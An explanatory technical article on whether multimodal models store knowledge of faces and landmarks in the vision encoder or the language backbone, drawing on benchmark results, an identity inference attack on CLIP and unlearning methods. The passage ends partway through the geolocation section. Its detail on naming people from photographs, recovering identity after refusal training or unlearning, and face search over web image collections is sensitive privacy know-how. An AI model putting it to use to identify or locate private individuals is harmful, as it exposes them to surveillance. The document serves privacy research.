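# Where multimodal models hold knowledge of faces and places: the vision encoder or the language backbone

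## What does it mean for a multimodal model to know a face or a place?

A multimodal model takes an image and text as input and produces text in reply. Given a photograph of a famous politician or the Eiffel Tower, many such models can give the name and many other facts about the subject. Most of these models combine two large neural networks that were first developed separately, a vision encoder and a language backbone. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A much smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the form that the language backbone takes as input. The backbone is a language model that receives the converted vectors along with the user's question and produces the answer. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, presents this three-part design as the common pattern in modern models.

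A developer who wants a multimodal model to stop identifying people has to choose which network to change. The obvious choice is to train the backbone not to name them, but that leaves the encoder unchanged, and how much that matters depends on what the encoder could already do. Measuring this is harder than it looks because "recognise" and "hold" each cover several different things, and researchers who measure different ones will locate the knowledge in different places.

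### One photograph, from pixels to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a convenient example because its parts are simple and public. A few months later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described LLaVA-1.5, which uses higher-resolution images and a slightly larger projector. Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a portrait and types "Who is this?"

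The portrait enters as a square of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts it into patches 14 pixels on a side, which makes the 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. Each patch becomes a vector, and the encoder's successive layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the left eye comes to depend on the rest of the face. In the set-up that *OnceSelect* (2026) documents, the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which the projector maps to vectors of 4,096 numbers. The backbone, an open chat model called Vicuna-7B, uses vectors of the same length for words. The projected vectors, called "visual tokens", take up places in the backbone's input just as words do, though a visual token need not correspond to any word.

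In symbols, for an image $X$, the original LLaVA computes

$$Z = g(X), \qquad H = W \cdot Z$$

where $g$ is the encoder, $W$ the projector (a single matrix in the original, a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5) and $H$ the visual tokens. The backbone then writes the answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on $H$, on the question and on the answer so far. Only vectors pass from the encoder to the backbone. If the answer contains a name, the backbone wrote it, which is one reason why it is tempting to suppose that the backbone must have held all the relevant knowledge.

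### Which parts the training changes

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions, and then trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. They kept the encoder frozen throughout, so anything it can do with faces comes from its earlier training.

"Visual Instruction Tuning" reports that LLaVA named Elon Musk in both a headshot and a meme that shows him dressed as a dog, although he appears nowhere in the data for either training stage. The link between his face and his name must therefore have come from the pretrained encoder or from Vicuna, the pretrained language model. The encoder is the more likely source, since it had trained on captioned photographs and Vicuna only on text. But Vicuna could have learned from written descriptions what Musk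 looks like, and two pictures are weak evidence.

In newer models, it is harder to tell which part holds the knowledge. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers now usually freeze the encoder and the backbone only while they align the projector, then train all three. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a large-scale example. The model's developers started with an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, trained only the projector on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts on roughly two trillion more. Their data included a large collection of named entities, including landmarks. After this training, what the model has learned about a landmark's name could be in any of the three parts. The model also sends features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the backbone.

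Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, note that Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the backbone, and that several recent models drop the encoder and feed image patches directly into the backbone. They also list models that still use a frozen encoder, including Meta's Muse Glimmer (2026). *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses "late fusion" for joining two pretrained networks and "early fusion" for mixing images and text from the beginning. The question of whether knowledge lies in the encoder or the backbone is clearest for late fusion with a frozen encoder, and makes no sense for a model without an encoder.

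Training the encoder along with the rest of the model appears to make little difference on general benchmarks. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares a frozen and a trainable encoder during the later training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and reports average scores of 68.63% and 68.42%. Brown and colleagues built models from scratch with equal total compute, and found that an encoder trained jointly with the backbone did as well at answering questions about images as one that had first been pretrained separately. The extra pretraining did improve the encoder's accuracy at classifying objects. Neither comparison measures how well the models name people. Brown and colleagues also used machine-written captions for the multimodal stage but the original web text for the encoder's pretraining, and machine-written captions may well contain fewer proper names. Neither result is therefore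 good evidence that the encoder's history is irrelevant to faces.

### How an encoder learns from captions

Names matter here because CLIP learned from images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each training step compares every image in a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in their runs) with every text in the batch. Only $N$ of the $N^2$ combinations are genuine pairs. The method is called contrastive training because it pushes the vectors of genuine pairs together and those of false pairs apart.

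The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If $u$ is the vector for an image and $v$ the vector for a caption,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To choose between several candidate captions, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a learned scale $s$ and converts the results into probabilities:

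$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,s \cos(u, v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s \cos(u, v_j)}}$$

The scale $s$ magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a portrait has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of Ana" and 0.25 with "a photo of Ben". With $s = 100$, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed, the odds in favour of Ana over Ben are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1.

This procedure can teach a network to link faces with names, even though no step refers to identity. If a batch contains several portraits of men in dark suits, and the captions give their names, a network that can tell the faces apart and tie each one to a name will match them better than a network that cannot. Radford and colleagues gathered their pairs with 500,000 search queries, which included the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many popular articles are about people and places, so these queries brought their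 names into the data. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that CLIP models learn to link names with faces.

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, which turns the words "Elon Musk" into a vector. Instead, a projector maps CLIP's image vectors into a form usable by a language model that wasn't trained alongside CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 also takes its patch vectors from the image encoder's second-to-last layer, whereas CLIP's contrastive objective compares one final vector per image. LLaVA therefore may not be able to produce a name that CLIP can match to a face.

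### Three abilities under one word

When a model answers "That is Marie Curie, the physicist who discovered radium", it has done at least three things. First, it has distinguished this face from others. This is face discrimination, the ability to tell whether two images show the same person, and it doesn't require names. A system could use it to sort an album of strangers into one pile per person. Second, the model has linked an appearance to a name, which is called name association. Third, it has stated linked facts, which are the things a model can say about someone once it has recognised them.

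A model can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A language model that has never processed an image can recite Curie's biography but can't get to those facts from her face. An encoder that sorts strangers perfectly has only discrimination. The third ability often draws on knowledge from text alone. Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA a film still and asked how the film ends, and LLaVA suggested that the couple were Jack and Rose from *Titanic* and went on to mention the sinking of the ship. They attribute that textual knowledge to the pretrained language model. A model that answers only "I don't know who this is" may lack one or more of the abilities, or it may have them all and have learned to decline.

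Knowledge of places can be divided in the same way. A model may match two views of a square taken from different corners, name the square, or state when the city built it. But places nest inside one another, so a model can identify the country in a photograph from the road markings and vegetation without matching any particular view. Faces have no close equivalent. Locating a photograph correctly is therefore weaker evidence that a model has stored knowledge about one place than naming a face correctly is that it has stored knowledge about one person.

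### Four meanings of "resides in"

Imagine a very small multimodal model that covers only two people, Ana and Ben. Its encoder turns any portrait of Ana into the numbers +1 and +1, and any portrait of Ben into −1 and −1. Its backbone uses only the second number. It has a rule that turns a positive value into "Ana" and a negative value into "Ben", and a separate entry recording that Ana is a dentist. Where is the link between Ana's face and her name?

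One way to locate this knowledge is to find where it can be read from the network. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors. A probe on the first number will separate Ana from Ben without error. But the researcher supplied the labels, and the probe would have learned swapped names just as easily. Its perfect accuracy shows that the encoder distinguishes the two people, but not that the encoder connects either of them with a name.

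Under a stricter definition, only information that causally affects the model's answer counts as knowledge. Suppose we run the model on Ana's portrait. If we overwrite the first number with Ben's value, the model still answers "Ana", but if we overwrite the second, it answers "Ben". Identity can be read from the first number, but the model doesn't use that number to answer. Causal tracing applies a related idea to real networks. Researchers disturb a run, restore one component's original activations, and check whether the original answer returns.

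Where the name is stored is a separate question. The second number determines which name the model outputs, but the encoder's weights contain a contrast between two faces, not a name. The weights that turn this contrast into a name are in the backbone.

Finally, an edit can break the link without changing the component that stores it. If the encoder weights behind the second number are set to zero, the model can no longer name Ana from a portrait. Someone who saw only the answers could conclude that the encoder had stored her name, but the link is still stored in the backbone's rule. The entry about dentistry is also intact, and a typed question would still retrieve it. Deleting the backbone's rule would also stop the model from naming Ana from a portrait, so that failure alone doesn't show where the link was stored.

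*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2025) alters one layer of LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder to change what the language backbone writes about a chosen celebrity. When such an edit works, it shows that changing the encoder is enough to stop the model from connecting the face to the name, but not whether the name was stored in the encoder or the backbone.

### What the backbone cannot recover

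With the weights fixed, the image can influence LLaVA's answer only through the encoder's output. Information theory has a general result about chains of this kind, the data-processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the identity of the person, $X$ the photograph, $Z$ the encoder's output and $A$ the answer, and hold the question fixed. Then

$$I(Y; A) \le I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; X)$$

where $I(Y; A)$, the mutual information, is the amount by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Each step can lose information about who is in the picture, and no step can add any. If the portraits of two sisters give exactly the same $Z$, the backbone receives the same input for both, and the probabilities of its answers will be the same for both, however large it is and however much text about either sister went into its training.

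So the encoder limits how well the model can tell one face or place from another, but it doesn't similarly limit where the name gets attached. Contrastive training may already have placed Ana's face close to her name, in which case the projector only has to carry that connection over to the backbone. Or the encoder may only give her face a distinctive vector, and the backbone may learn to output "Ana" for that vector during multimodal training. Both arrangements satisfy the inequality, and the two models could behave identically.

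The ceiling limits the model only where the encoder discards information, and the encoder may discard less than one would expect. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes in 338,688 colour values (336 × 336 pixels in three colours) and outputs 589,824 numbers (576 vectors of 1,024), so the size of its output does not force it to discard anything. A distinction may also survive in $Z$ in a form that the projector and backbone never learned to use, so when a model confuses two people, its encoder may still distinguish them.

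A model can use context to name a person without recognizing the face. If the user types "this is my colleague Ana", or pastes in a news caption, the name reaches the backbone as text. A name on a badge in the picture still passes through the encoder, but the encoder only has to preserve the letters, and the face could be a blur. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA reads text in images well, although its training data rarely covered this skill. The problem is worse for places because streets are full of signs. A test of face or building recognition has to crop or mask such clues, or it will partly measure reading.

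### Terms for taking knowledge away

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the knowledge the model must keep. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that it may still be able to fulfil.

For unlearning, Cai and colleagues state a demanding standard: the result should be functionally equivalent to a model that someone had retrained on the retain set alone. In practice they look for weights $\theta$ that solve

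$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \alpha \, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

which keeps the error on the retain set low while raising it on the forget set, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

Suppose Ana's portraits are the forget set and Ben's are the retain set. Refusal training would leave the naming rule in place and train the backbone to withhold its result. Language-only unlearning, which changes only the backbone, would delete the part of the rule that yields "Ana". After either one, the encoder still outputs +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, so anyone who can read those numbers and has one labelled portrait of each person can name them both again. Encoder unlearning, which changes only the encoder, can also be incomplete. If it erases only the second number, the model stops naming Ana, but the first number still distinguishes her from Ben.

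## Can a vision encoder name people without a language model?

In the toy model with Ana and Ben, the encoder held only a contrast between the two faces, and the backbone stored the names. CLIP, by contrast, learns to match images with text before any language backbone is involved. Given a portrait of a famous person and a list of names, CLIP often picks the right name. But it needs both its image encoder and its text encoder to do this, and LLaVA leaves out the text encoder. The image encoder alone can only match a face to other pictures, so someone has to label those pictures with names.

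### The first tests

Radford and colleagues tested whether CLIP could name celebrities in the 2021 paper that introduced the model, as part of a study of possible surveillance uses. They took about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures, and had CLIP choose each person's name from a list, the same way it chooses between captions. They did not train CLIP for this task or give it any labelled photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct first choices for four versions of CLIP. The RN50 versions have an older, convolutional image encoder, in three sizes.

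| Image encoder | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| RN50x64 | 56.4 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
| RN50x16 | 52.7 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| RN50x4 | 52.8 | 38.1 | 37.3 |
| Random guessing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The best model's accuracy falls by barely one percentage point when the list of names doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. Radford and colleagues judged that the results were not competitive with commercial products such as Google's celebrity recogniser. They also predicted that models would need fewer training images to link a face with a name as they improved. The CelebA dataset contains mostly lighter-skinned faces, and they could not control for race, gender or age.

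In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published the same year, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues looked for single neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one concept. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe one of these neurons, which responds to pictures of Jesus Christ, crosses and crowns of thorns. This shows that the image encoder can form a concept of a particular person without help from the text encoder when the model is used. But it is weak evidence about faces, because there are no photographs of Jesus, so the neuron must be responding to artistic convention and religious symbols. The name "Jesus Christ neuron" also comes from the researchers, who chose it after looking at what activated the neuron.

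Both findings predate LLaVA, and neither measures how often someone has to appear in the training data before CLIP can name them.

### One name out of a thousand

Hintersdorf and colleagues studied this as a privacy problem, asking whether an outsider can tell from a model's answers alone if photographs of a particular person were in its training data. Their method, the identity inference attack, assumes that CLIP will pick someone's name out of a long list only if it was trained on pictures of that person together with the name. The attacker needs photographs of the person, their name, and the ability to query the model.

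The attacker inserts each candidate name into a caption template such as "a photo of X". For photograph $x_m$ and template $p_n$, the predicted name is

$$\hat{z}_{m,n} = \arg\max_{z \in Z} \; \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(x_m),\, E_{\text{txt}}(p_n \oplus z)\big)$$

where $Z$ is the list of names, $E_{\text{img}}$ and $E_{\text{txt}}$ are CLIP's two encoders, and $p_n \oplus z$ is the template with the name filled in. The photographs then vote. For each template, the most frequent prediction becomes that template's answer. If the right name wins for at least $\tau$ templates, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues used 1,000 names, 21 templates and up to 30 photographs per person, and set $\tau = 1$.

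A small version shows how forgiving that threshold is. Take five photographs of Ana, three templates, and a list with only three names: Ana, Carol and Diane. For the first photograph and the template "a photo of X", suppose the similarities are 0.27 for Ana, 0.24 for Carol and 0.22 for Diane. Ana wins, and the size of her lead doesn't matter. Repeating this for every photograph and template might give:

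| Template | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of X" | Ana | Ana | Carol | Ana | Diane | Ana |
| "X at a gala" | Carol | Ana | Carol | Diane | Carol | Carol |
| "actress X" | Ana | Diane | Diane | Carol | Diane | Diane |

One template out of three yields "Ana", so with $\tau = 1$ the attack classifies Ana as present in the training data. But CLIP chose her name in 5 of the 15 comparisons, the same number that guessing among three names would produce on average. With 1,000 names, guessing is very unlikely to produce such a result. Still, the attack's success rate measures how many people are detected, and the share of photographs that CLIP names correctly can be much lower.

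Hintersdorf and colleagues first attacked three public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, an open dataset of 400 million captioned images. They needed people who were in the dataset and people who were not, but the second group was hard to find. All 507 actors they took from an existing face collection appeared in the captions. They then tried 18 European actors they expected to be obscure on English-language websites, and 10 of those appeared too. The final test had 144 people who appeared fewer than 300 times and 8 who did not appear at all. With 30 photographs per person, the attack detected more than 69% of the 144 for every model and wrongly flagged none of the 8.

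Eight people are too few to establish a false-positive rate of zero. If the attack wrongly flagged 31% of absent people, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the eight. Sorting people by caption search is also imperfect, since a caption can name an actor whose face isn't in the picture or omit one whose face is.

Their second experiment is much stronger on both counts. It used Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 2.8 million images whose makers had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor". Hintersdorf and colleagues chose 200 celebrities who seemed to be rare or absent in it, then added photographs of 100 of them with captions that named them, and added none of the other 100. They trained 18 models from scratch, one for each combination of three image-encoder designs and six numbers of photographs per person, from 1 to 75.

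With 75 photographs per person, the attack detected more than 95% of the people whom the researchers had added to the training data and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the rest. With 10 photographs, it still detected about two people in three. With a single photograph among 2.8 million, it detected 24.9% for the ViT-B/32 model, though each model processed that photograph 50 times during training. Because the researchers chose whose captioned photographs to include, the result shows that those photographs caused the models to link names with faces.

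It is less certain exactly what CLIP linked, because Hintersdorf and colleagues made the wrong names by randomly combining common American first names and surnames instead of using the names of other celebrities. A model that had learned only to match pictures of actors with names from captions of actors could pick the right name for someone in its training data without recognising the face, because that name would be one of the few familiar ones on the list. This shortcut would fail for someone outside the training data, whose face and name would both be new, so the comparison group could not show whether CLIP was using it. The shortcut is far less useful in Radford and colleagues' test, where all the candidates were celebrities, and CLIP still chose correctly from 1,000 names 43.3% of the time.

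### What the text encoder contributes

None of these tests involved a language backbone, but the vision encoder did only part of the naming. The text encoder supplied the name vectors that each portrait vector was compared with. LLaVA's developers did not take the text encoder, so they had no name vectors, even though their portrait vectors may lie close to the right ones.

The text encoder has to do its work only once, however. If someone stores the vectors for 500 names, they can delete the text encoder and still name people by computing

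$$s_j = u \cdot v_j$$

for the portrait's vector $u$ and each stored name vector $v_j$, both scaled to length one, and taking the highest score. A linear probe has much the same form, but its $v_j$ come from the researcher's labels. CLIP's name vectors were already fixed in pretraining, so swapped names would score badly. High accuracy with these vectors is therefore evidence of name association, which a probe's accuracy could never provide.

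The best recent figures come from Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*. They matched photographs of 500 celebrities to a list of those celebrities' names, averaging each name's vector over four templates. They also subtracted the average image vector from the images and the average name vector from the names, because CLIP-style models keep images and texts in somewhat separate regions. Guessing would put the right name first for 0.2% of photographs. CLIP did so for 88.7%, MetaCLIP, which was trained on different data, for 70.1%, and SigLIP, which also has a different training objective, for 47.0%.

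So the newer encoders are not better at naming celebrities. It is unclear why SigLIP does so much worse, since it differs from CLIP in its data, objective and image patch size. CLIP's score is far above its 59.2% in 2021, even though Rubab and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP and a list five times as long. The improvement must come largely from the choice of celebrities and photographs and from the scoring method.

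Rubab and colleagues also ran an experiment that pulls face discrimination and name association apart. They took several dedicated face recognisers, which are networks trained only on faces and identity labels, with no text. For each photograph in a training set they computed the recogniser's vector $a_i$ and CLIP's vector $c_i$, and then found the matrix $W$ that best converts one into the other:

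$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \big\lVert (a_i - \mu_a) W - (c_i - \mu_c) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average vectors of the two networks. The fitting uses only pairs of vectors for the same picture, with no names and no pictures of the people in the test photographs. At test time, the face recogniser processes a new portrait in place of CLIP's image encoder, the matrix converts its vector, and CLIP's text encoder encodes the names.

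With AdaFace-ViT, a transformer and the best of the recognisers, this combination matched 63.0% of photographs to the right name. With ArcFace, a widely used convolutional recogniser, the figure was 16.7%. Without the matrix, every recogniser scored at chance. The matrix can't add information about who is in a picture, so the recogniser must supply the distinctions between faces, while the text encoder supplies the names. A network that has learned only to tell faces apart can therefore name celebrities when a single matrix connects it to a text encoder that has learned their names.

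### Matching photographs

An image encoder can identify people without a text encoder if there are labelled photographs to compare against. The user computes a vector for the unknown portrait, finds the labelled photograph with the closest vector, and copies its label.

Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, tested CLIP's vision encoders on all of CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. For each photograph, they found the nearest other photograph in the collection. This nearest photograph showed the same person 80.95% of the time with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 87.61% with a popular open-source face-recognition library. At least one of the five nearest photographs showed the same person 89.88% of the time with the best CLIP model and 92.27% with the library. Accuracy rose with CLIP model size up to a point, then fell.

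When Radford and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 on the same collection, it picked the right name from 1,000 only 43.3% of the time. The nearest-photograph test is easier, because CelebA has about 20 photographs per person and only one of them needs to look similar. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that CLIP can tell apart many celebrities it cannot name.

Image search can connect a photograph to a name, because the captions of matching images might contain it. Bhat and Jain used CLIP vectors to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, for matches to 1,000 CelebA photographs. For 728 of them, the search returned at least three images within the distance typical of two photographs of the same person. But Bhat and Jain used CLIP's own distances to decide which results were valid, so the figure of 728 does not establish how often the images showed the right person.

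Their comparison on CelebA probably also favours CLIP, because the closest photograph may come from the same event, with the same clothes and backdrop, and the library they chose is not among the strongest face recognisers. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) make a more demanding comparison in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*. They set a threshold so that only a fixed share of pairs showing different people pass as matches (the false match rate), then measured the share of pairs showing the same person that pass (the true match rate). The following table gives true match rates in percent at a false match rate of 0.01%. LFW is a standard set of news photographs. The WebFace test covers 50,000 people in tightly cropped pictures, in five groups of 10,000.

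| Network | LFW, tight crop | LFW, wide crop | WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 63.49 | 70.68 | 30.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder | 63.48 | 70.68 | 30.86 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 64.97 | 81.73 | 32.58 |
| ArcFace | 98.86 | 32.88 | 98.67 |
| AdaFace | 99.09 | 77.31 | 99.29 |

LLaVA-1.5's encoder scores almost exactly the same as CLIP's at telling faces apart. This is expected, because the encoder stayed frozen while the language backbone was trained.

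The two LFW columns show that part of this ability depends little on faces. CLIP and OpenCLIP score higher when the crop includes hair, shoulders and background (almost 17 points higher for OpenCLIP), whereas the dedicated recognisers score lower. An encoder that matches two photographs of a politician may therefore be relying partly on hairstyle or setting.

The false match rate also determines how such a system can be used. Someone who compares a portrait with photographs of 10,000 strangers will get about 100 false matches at a rate of 1%, and about one at 0.01%. At the 0.01% rate, CLIP misses more than two thirds of the true pairs in WebFace, while AdaFace misses fewer than one in a hundred. CLIP can help sort a small photo album or choose among a few dozen suspects, but it would be a poor tool for searching for someone among all the residents of a city.

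General encoders pick up some information that dedicated recognisers miss. Sony and colleagues combined AdaFace's scores with those from the vision encoder of BLIP-2, another multimodal model, on IJB-B, a difficult benchmark. The true match rate rose from 72.64% to 83.31% at a false match rate of 0.0001%.

### Encoders that never trained on captions

If captions teach CLIP about people, encoders that learn from images alone should do worse. The main example is the DINO family, whose encoders learn without names by giving matching outputs for different altered views of one image. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) compared 41 models on face matching with no extra training, using only the cosine similarity between image vectors. At a lenient false match rate of 1%, the true match rate on LFW was 96.77% for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14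 and 91.73% for CLIP ViT-L/14. Four sizes of DINOv2 scored between 24.73% and 31.30%, and the original DINO scored 15.37%. SAM, which learned to outline objects, scored no higher than 5.80%.

Captions can't fully explain this large difference. ALIGN was trained on more than a billion images with text but scored only 50.67%. The vision encoders of InternVL3, a recent multimodal model, scored 37.17% and 47.50%.

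Raw cosine similarity is also a crude measure of identity, because it depends on everything in the vector, including pose, lighting and background. Identity may account for only a small part of the variation. When Rubab and colleagues fitted their matrices, a standard penalty on large weights made naming less accurate. They say this is because the penalty suppresses directions in which vectors vary little, which is where fine differences of identity lie. If so, an encoder can hold a good deal of identity information and still do badly on comparisons of whole vectors.

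ALIGN looks like such a case. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) tried to match CLIP's vector for one photograph with ALIGN's vectors for others. Without any conversion, the closest ALIGN vector belonged to the right person 0.20% of the time. After they centred the vectors and applied a rotation fitted to other people's photographs, this rose to 94.59%. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can't create distinctions that were missing before. This test was easier than the one in which ALIGN scored 50.67%, because it used frontal portraits and only required finding the nearest match, but ALIGN evidently separates faces better than that score suggests.

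Researchers can look for this hidden information by training linear probes on the frozen vectors. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) does this for CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, an encoder for detecting copied images. It treats identity in all four as a privacy risk to measure, although none was trained with identity labels. In its plot of CLIP's vectors, photographs visibly cluster by person. A probe trained on some people and tested on others is a fairer test of what an encoder retains than raw similarity. DINOv2's low scores therefore show that it matches faces poorly without further training, but they don't show that it discards identity.

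Unlike CLIP, DINO has no text encoder and was never trained on names, so it can't be used to name a face without adding labelled photographs or connecting it to another model. Rubab and colleagues did not try their naming matrix on DINOv2, though the result would be informative. None of these studies tests SigLIP 2, the encoder Qwen3-VL's developers started with, so the 47.0% for the older SigLIP is the nearest available figure for the encoders in many current models.

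### People who are not famous

Nearly all the results so far are for celebrities. To test how CLIP's naming accuracy depends on fame, Rubab and colleagues grouped the people in LFW by how many photographs of each person the dataset contains, which they used as a rough proxy for how often that person appears on the web.

| Photographs in LFW | Correct names (CLIP) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% |
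| 4–10 | 39.4% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% |
| More than 50 | 87.1% |

The trend is steep and never reverses. The last figure is based on few people, since LFW contains only 2.3 photographs per person on average. Even the people with a single photograph made the news. A plumber or a schoolteacher is likely to be less visible online, so CLIP will probably name them less than 16.0% of the time.

Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion with counts from the training data. On LAION-400M, their attack detected about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times. Each person's photographs made up a share of the dataset some 30 to 60 times smaller than that of someone with 10 photographs in CC3M, yet the attack detected both groups at similar rates. The LAION model was also larger, which may have helped. Still, being a tiny fraction of an enormous dataset seems to offer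 a person little protection, and the number of captioned photographs of them probably matters more.

For ethical reasons, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested only celebrities and other public figures, so they offer no direct evidence about private individuals. The best substitute is the 24.9% detection rate after one captioned photograph. It shows that one such photograph is sometimes enough, but not that CLIP can name a quarter of everyone with one captioned picture online. The dataset was small, the attacker had 30 more photographs of the person, one successful template was enough to count as a detection, and the wrong names were random.

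All the naming tests above also include the right answer on the list. Someone who photographs a stranger doesn't know which names to include, and any list they come up with may omit the stranger. Rubab and colleagues simulated this by listing only half of the celebrities whose photographs they tested and allowing the system to reject a face. When they set the threshold so that it wrongly named 1% of the photographs of unlisted people, CLIP accepted and correctly named 55.5% of the photographs of listed people, with large variation between runs. The figure for SigLIP was 21.0%. Lengthening the list reduces accuracy less than one might expect. With 4,000 names instead of 500, the accuracy of one of the dedicated recognisers connected to CLIP fell from 61.0% to 49.5%, and CLIP's own accuracy declined in parallel.

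If a person's name never appeared beside their picture in the training data, CLIP could not have learned to link the two. The text encoder is then of little use for naming them, and erasing names from the model would change nothing. CLIP can still match them to a labelled photograph, because telling faces apart doesn't depend on knowing names, but this may work less well for unfamiliar faces. In tight crops at the same false match rate, CLIP's true match rate falls from 63.49% on the news photographs of LFW to 30.86% on WebFace. Sony and colleagues did not separate the effect of fame from that of harder pictures, so the reason for the drop is unknown.

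## Can a vision encoder recognise landmarks and locations?

For CLIP, a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower is much like a celebrity. It looks distinctive, and many photographs of it online have captions that name it. CLIP has probably never trained on a caption that names an ordinary street in a small town, but the street's signs, plants and road markings can still indicate roughly where it is.

Recognising a landmark, like naming a face, depends on a stored link between one appearance and one name. Inferring a location means combining many weaker clues, each of which fits thousands of places. A language model could have learned what some of these clues mean from text alone. An encoder might therefore infer the location itself, or only pass on the clues for the backbone to interpret. Most tests of geolocation, the task of working out where someone took a photograph, mix landmarks with ordinary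 scenes.

### Countries and coordinates

While developing CLIP, Radford and colleagues noticed that it recognised many places, and they built a test called Country211 to measure this ability. They took photographs with GPS coordinates from a large public collection, kept the 211 countries that had at least 300 of them, and sampled 200 training and 100 test photographs for each country. CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the caption naming the correct country 32.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

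A linear probe trained on the same encoder's features reached 42.9%. The same kind of probe scored 17.5% and 17.7% on two vision transformers trained on labelled pictures of objects, without captions. So the encoder has learned a good deal about countries, and as with faces, its features separate them better than matching images to names through the text encoder does.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, training on photographs similar to those in Country211 made countries easier to tell apart without helping the model to name them. Radford and colleagues trained one small CLIP model on captioned pictures from the collection behind Country211, and another on an equally large sample of CLIP's usual data. The probe scored 23.1% on the first model and 17.3% on the second, but their scores with country names were almost identical, at 5.2% and 5.3%.

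Country211 doesn't separate landmarks from other clues, since a flag, a shop sign or the food on a table can also give away a country. Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on IM2GPS, an older benchmark that scores guesses by their distance from the true location. For each test photograph, they found the most similar of one million reference photographs and took its coordinates as the guess. The table gives the percentage of guesses within each distance for CLIP and for two geolocation systems built by other researchers.

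| System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, nearest photograph | 13.9 | 32.9 | 43.0 | 62.0 | 79.3 |
| PlaNet | 8.4 | 24.5 | 37.6 | 53.6 | 71.3 |
| ISNs | 16.9 | 43.0 | 51.9 | 66.7 | 80.2 |

CLIP is nearly as accurate as the better system at the scale of a continent, but less accurate at the scale of a city. This method compares a photograph with reference photographs without using place names, much like matching a portrait to labelled photographs. It can only be right to within a kilometre if one of the reference photographs was taken that close to the true location, which is much more likely at a tourist attraction than on a country road.

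### Neurons for parts of the world

Goh and colleagues, who found the Jesus Christ neuron in CLIP's image encoder, also found neurons that respond to particular geographic regions. A region neuron may respond to the written names of countries and cities, local architecture, clothing, wildlife, script, and the faces of well-known people from the area. On an unlabelled world map, it responds most to its own region. The regions range in size from the whole northern hemisphere to the west coast of the United States.

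Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the neurons in the layer they studied are regional, though the figure depends on the definition. In the model they examined most closely, only 2.5% of neurons had geographic terms as all five of their strongest words, while a looser definition would give up to 8%. Many other neurons carry some geographic information as a side effect, such as a neuron for entrepreneurship that also responds to California on a map.

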